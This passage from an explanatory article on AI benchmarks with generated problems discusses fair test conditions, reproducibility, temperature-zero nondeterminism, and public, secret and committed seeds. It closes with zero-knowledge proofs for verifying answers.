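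Long prompts favour models that handle long inputs well. Without the superstring problem, whose prompts are the longest in NPPC, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average would fall from 49% to about 46%, while o3-mini's would stay at 51%. Reading long inputs is a useful skill, so a benchmark may reasonably test it, but readers need to know that the average includes it.

| Choice | Models likely to benefit |
|---|---|
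| A low limit on output | Those that reason briefly |
| A strict answer format | Those that follow formatting instructions closely |
| Access to code and solvers | Those that program well |
| A large token budget | Newer models, on some benchmarks |
| An equal budget in dollars | Cheap models, if they can check their own answers |
| Many attempts | Those whose attempts vary |

Testing every model under identical conditions is not always fairest. A limit of 7,500 tokens, for example, cuts off models that need 10,000 to finish. Letting each developer choose the conditions would avoid that, but the results would then partly reflect how much the developer spent. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. Readers can then compare models at the budget they would use and see whether scores were still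 rising at the largest budget.

A fair report should give the problem settings as well as the level number, since operators may redefine the levels. It should say which models the designers used to tune the levels, whether all models faced the same instances, and how large the error is in each gap between models. It should also list the tools allowed, the limits on tokens, money and attempts, and the share of answers the software couldn't read. For the two imaginary models above, the report might read: "On the same 90 3SAT formulas, each with 80 variables and 342 clauses, A solved 50 and B solved 41. A alone solved 15 and B alone solved 6, so the gap is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5. Each model had one attempt, 64,000 tokens and no tools. Two of B's answers were unreadable, and the designers used neither model to set the level."

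## Repeating a result when the questions are new each time

Suppose another laboratory wants to repeat the imaginary comparison above, in which A solved 50 of 90 formulas and B solved 41. It could rebuild the same 90 formulas, run both models again to see whether they still solve 50 and 41, or draw 90 new formulas to see whether A still wins. People call all three reproducibility, and an ever-scaling benchmark affects each differently.

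The original questions are harder to rebuild with a generator than with a static benchmark, which a laboratory can download as a file, because a small change to the generator's code may produce different questions. Getting the same score again is about as hard with either, since the main obstacles come from the models and the servers that run them. Checking the conclusion on new questions is much easier with a generator, which needs only a new seed, while someone would have to write a second set of questions for a static benchmark.

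A new draw of questions can confirm the conclusion without giving the same numbers. A led by 10 points, with a standard error of 5. If we know nothing else about the two models, there is about an 8% chance that B would tie or beat A on 90 new formulas.

### Rebuilding the same questions

The safest way to preserve a test is to save the instances themselves. To show how they generated the instances, or to generate more, the operators also have to record the generator's inputs and the version of every program involved.

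| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Generator version | A programmer swaps two random choices, and seed 7 gives a different list |
| Difficulty parameters | "Level 10" means 80 variables one year and 120 the next |
| Seed | Nobody can tell which of the possible tests the models took |
| Random-number library | The same seed starts a different sequence |
| Prompt template | The same formula comes with a different example or answer format |
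| Verifier version | An answer that passed last year now fails |

Repeating a result also depends on the random-number library, which is easy to forget. Python's standard library and NumPy, a popular add-on, give different sequences for seed 7. Python's developers guarantee that a seed will keep giving the same random fractions in later versions, but not the same shuffles or choices from a list.

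Eisner provides a command that rebuilds any puzzle from its seed, and publishes a hash of every source file. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the string, so readers can check that they have the same code.

Changes to marking software have altered many published scores. In *About GSM8K Scores*, a user called Weyaxi noticed that some models' GSM8K results were rising sharply on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of AI models. The leaderboard's staff replied that a bug had lowered the scores of about 150 models and that they had rerun the test. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, another user, SandInTheDunes, passed on a complaint that the checker had rejected correct answers to other mathematics questions. The staff explained that models with this problem didn't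 follow the format of the examples in the prompt. Hugging Face announced a new checker and updated rankings in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*.

Outsiders can't account for such changes unless they know which version produced a score. In the forum post *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the latest version of the test software, couldn't match a published score, and asked for the exact version and options.

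A faulty verifier is easier to fix than a faulty generator. If the operators have kept the models' answers, they can regrade them all, including those from models that no longer exist. If they change the generator or the prompt, they have to run every model again, because the old answers belong to different questions.

### Running the same model twice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Yang and colleagues kept this randomness in NPPC because models perform better with it, so a model may solve a formula on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 45 formulas and a 10% chance of solving each of another 45. Its score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points if every run uses these same 90 formulas, compared with 5.3 points if each run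 uses new formulas of the same kinds.

Repeated runs often differ even with the temperature set to zero, which should make them identical because the software always picks the most likely token. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to how servers group requests from different users into batches. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order can change the sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

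Software that keeps the order fixed made all 1,000 answers identical, but it cut the server's output by about a third. People who run a model on their own machines can accept that slowdown. Commercial services don't guarantee identical answers, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that results may vary even at temperature zero.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs of the same test. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found similar amounts of this variation in different models and concluded that gaps between their scores more likely come from differences between the models. Averaging the scores from several runs is a simple way to reduce the variation.

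Temperature zero can also make a score less informative about new questions. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, averaging many attempts at each question estimates these chances, which have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance is above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, which raises the variance across questions to 1/4. On 90 questions, the standard error is 3.0 points with many attempts at normal temperature and 5.3 points at temperature zero. The same model's expected score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, it rises from 67% at normal temperature to 75% at temperature zero.

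*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the temperature setting, and that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts the setting but drops it without warning. A researcher could therefore record "temperature 0" without realizing that the model was sampling at random.

The model behind a name may also change. DeepSeek-V3's NPPC score rose by ten points after an update, so a record that gave only the name would not show which version was tested. DeepSeek announced that update, but *NanoZK* (2026) points out that a provider could silently substitute a cheaper model, store the weights at lower precision or return cached answers. Once a model is withdrawn, only the answers recorded during testing remain.

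### Public and secret seeds

Publishing the seed lets anyone rebuild a test and check the marking. It also lets developers train on the exact questions, and a model that can run the generator may be able to recover the planted solutions. Keeping the seed secret prevents both, but then outsiders have to trust the tester.

Readers have to trust the tester a lot, because choosing among seeds can create a large false lead. Suppose two models are equally good and typically disagree on 21 of 90 formulas. The gap between their scores then averages zero, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A tester who tried 100 seeds and published only the most favourable one could expect to show the preferred model about 13 points ahead, even with sound formulas and correctly marked answers.

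Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner guards the questions but publishes specifications and studies of what the scores predict. This approach suits a generator well, because the operators can publish the code and hide only the seed. Developers can still practise on the generator with their own seeds, as Eisner acknowledges.

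Test questions also stay secret for less time with AI models than with students. Truong and colleagues note that testing a commercial model means sending its provider every question in full, and that the provider may keep them. It is therefore best to use each secret seed only once.

### A frozen set beside fresh draws

Operators can get both repeatable results and new questions by publishing one fixed set of instances and drawing new ones for further tests. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) does this for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Someone who hears that Pip is a bird may conclude that Pip can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Pip is a penguin. In some tasks, the model works out which claims still hold. In others, it must change the rules or facts to make a given claim hold or fail, and a program applies the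 change to check whether it works.

The generator produces an instance

x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s)

where τ is one of 12 tasks, ℓ is one of 15 levels and s is the seed. The settings p and c, with two options each, determine how to rank conflicting arguments. The frozen set has two instances for every combination of task, level and settings, or 12 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,440. Deveci and colleagues also fix the version of the program that evaluates the arguments, and record the versions of the question set, prompt and scoring rules with each result.

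On the frozen set, the 18 models' scores ranged from zero for the smallest Qwen3.5 to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 18 did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Gemini's score fell from 88.1% on the five lowest levels to 76.5% on the five highest, so even the best of these models still has some room to improve on this set.

The clearest test of a conclusion on new instances is a training experiment by Deveci and colleagues. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on newly generated problems, then tested it on the frozen set and on another 1,440 instances it had not trained on.

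| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| Held-out | 20.4% | 53.3% |

Scores on the frozen and held-out sets differ by less than a point, so the conclusion that training more than doubled the success rate doesn't depend on which instances the researchers drew. A model that had memorised the frozen set would have scored lower on the held-out one. The researchers tested the other 17 models only on the frozen set, so most of the ranking hasn't been checked this way, though anyone with the generator can now do so.

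Two sets of questions from the same generator would share any mistake in its code. Few benchmarks have been checked for this by marking answers again with a separately written program. Deveci and colleagues did so with a program for evaluating arguments, and no overall score changed by more than 0.1 points.

### Seeds that nobody can choose

A commitment scheme lets operators fix a seed in public before they reveal it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs. The published commitment must reveal nothing about the message (hiding), and nobody can feasibly pass it off later as a commitment to a different message (binding). For a benchmark, the procedure would be as follows:

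1. The operators choose a secret seed s and a long random string r, called a salt, and publish a hash of the two together.
2. They generate the instances from s, test the models and publish the scores.
3. They publish s and r. Anyone can recompute the hash, confirm that the seed is the promised one and rebuild the test.

The salt protects short seeds. Without it, a developer could hash all four billion possible seeds in seconds on a graphics card and see which one matched.

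Related schemes exist mostly as prototypes. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) reports a small pilot in which a judge model commits to its score before it is given the name of the model that wrote the answer. *TRUCE* (2024) presents a working platform for private tests, in which the owner of a test set commits to it and then proves that the evaluation used the same set. Committing to a generator's seed would be simpler, because a single number determines the whole test.

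A commitment stops the operators from changing the seed after they see the results, but they could still have tried 100 seeds on the same models before committing to one. To rule that out, they have to use a seed that depends on something they don't control.

SMT-COMP, a yearly competition for logic solvers similar to Z3, already does this. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out how the random seed is chosen. Each entrant submits a whole number. The organisers add these up, keep the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰, and add 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index, ignoring any remaining decimals. If the entrants' numbers were 42 and 21,223 and the index opened at 20,123.45, the seed would be 21,265 + 2,012,345 = 2,033,610. The rules also name the function that turns this seed into random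 numbers.

When the seed is set matters as much as the sum used to calculate it. In 2025, SMT-COMP required final versions of the solvers by 27 June and took the index value on 30 June. The last team to enter therefore could not choose a number that would produce a favourable seed, and no team could adapt its solver to the selected problems. The competition uses the seed to select and scramble problems from an existing library, but the same method would work for a program that generates new problems.

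Such a seed is public as soon as the market opens, which is a problem if the models under test can run the generator. Operators could combine the two methods by committing to a secret number before the market opens and computing the seed from that number and the index value. Neither they nor the developers could then choose the seed, and it would stay secret until the operators revealed their number, provided they didn't leak it.

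The models also have to stay fixed. Solver teams upload their programs, and for a similar contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the exact code version of most of the tools. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam for language models that follows the same order. Developers submit a model or name a version on their servers, the organisers then reveal the problems for scoring, and everything becomes public afterwards. If a model runs on a company's servers, the organisers would still have to trust the company not to change it.

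### Proofs about hidden answers

Cryptography can also let the public check the marking while the answers stay secret. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), an early example, proposed publishing questions on sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism with only hashes of the correct answers. Each question needs one correct answer in one exact form, so the method wouldn't suit 3SAT, where a formula can have many solutions.

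Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *P⁴Bench*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The benchmark's problems are public. A model's provider submits a proof that it has a correct answer, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. They tested leading models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) and discrete logarithms. A small discrete logarithm problem is to find a power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. One answer is 3⁴, because 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. They report that the proofs were practical to make and check, and that the scores separated the models.

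A proof that an answer is correct doesn't show what produced it. A provider could solve the formula with an ordinary SAT solver and submit the proof as the model's work. To rule that out, the provider would also have to prove that a particular model produced the answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes proofs of this kind for benchmark results, but they require far more computation than running the model. *NanoZK* measured such proofs only on single blocks of a very small network, and estimated the speed for GPT-2, a model from 2019.
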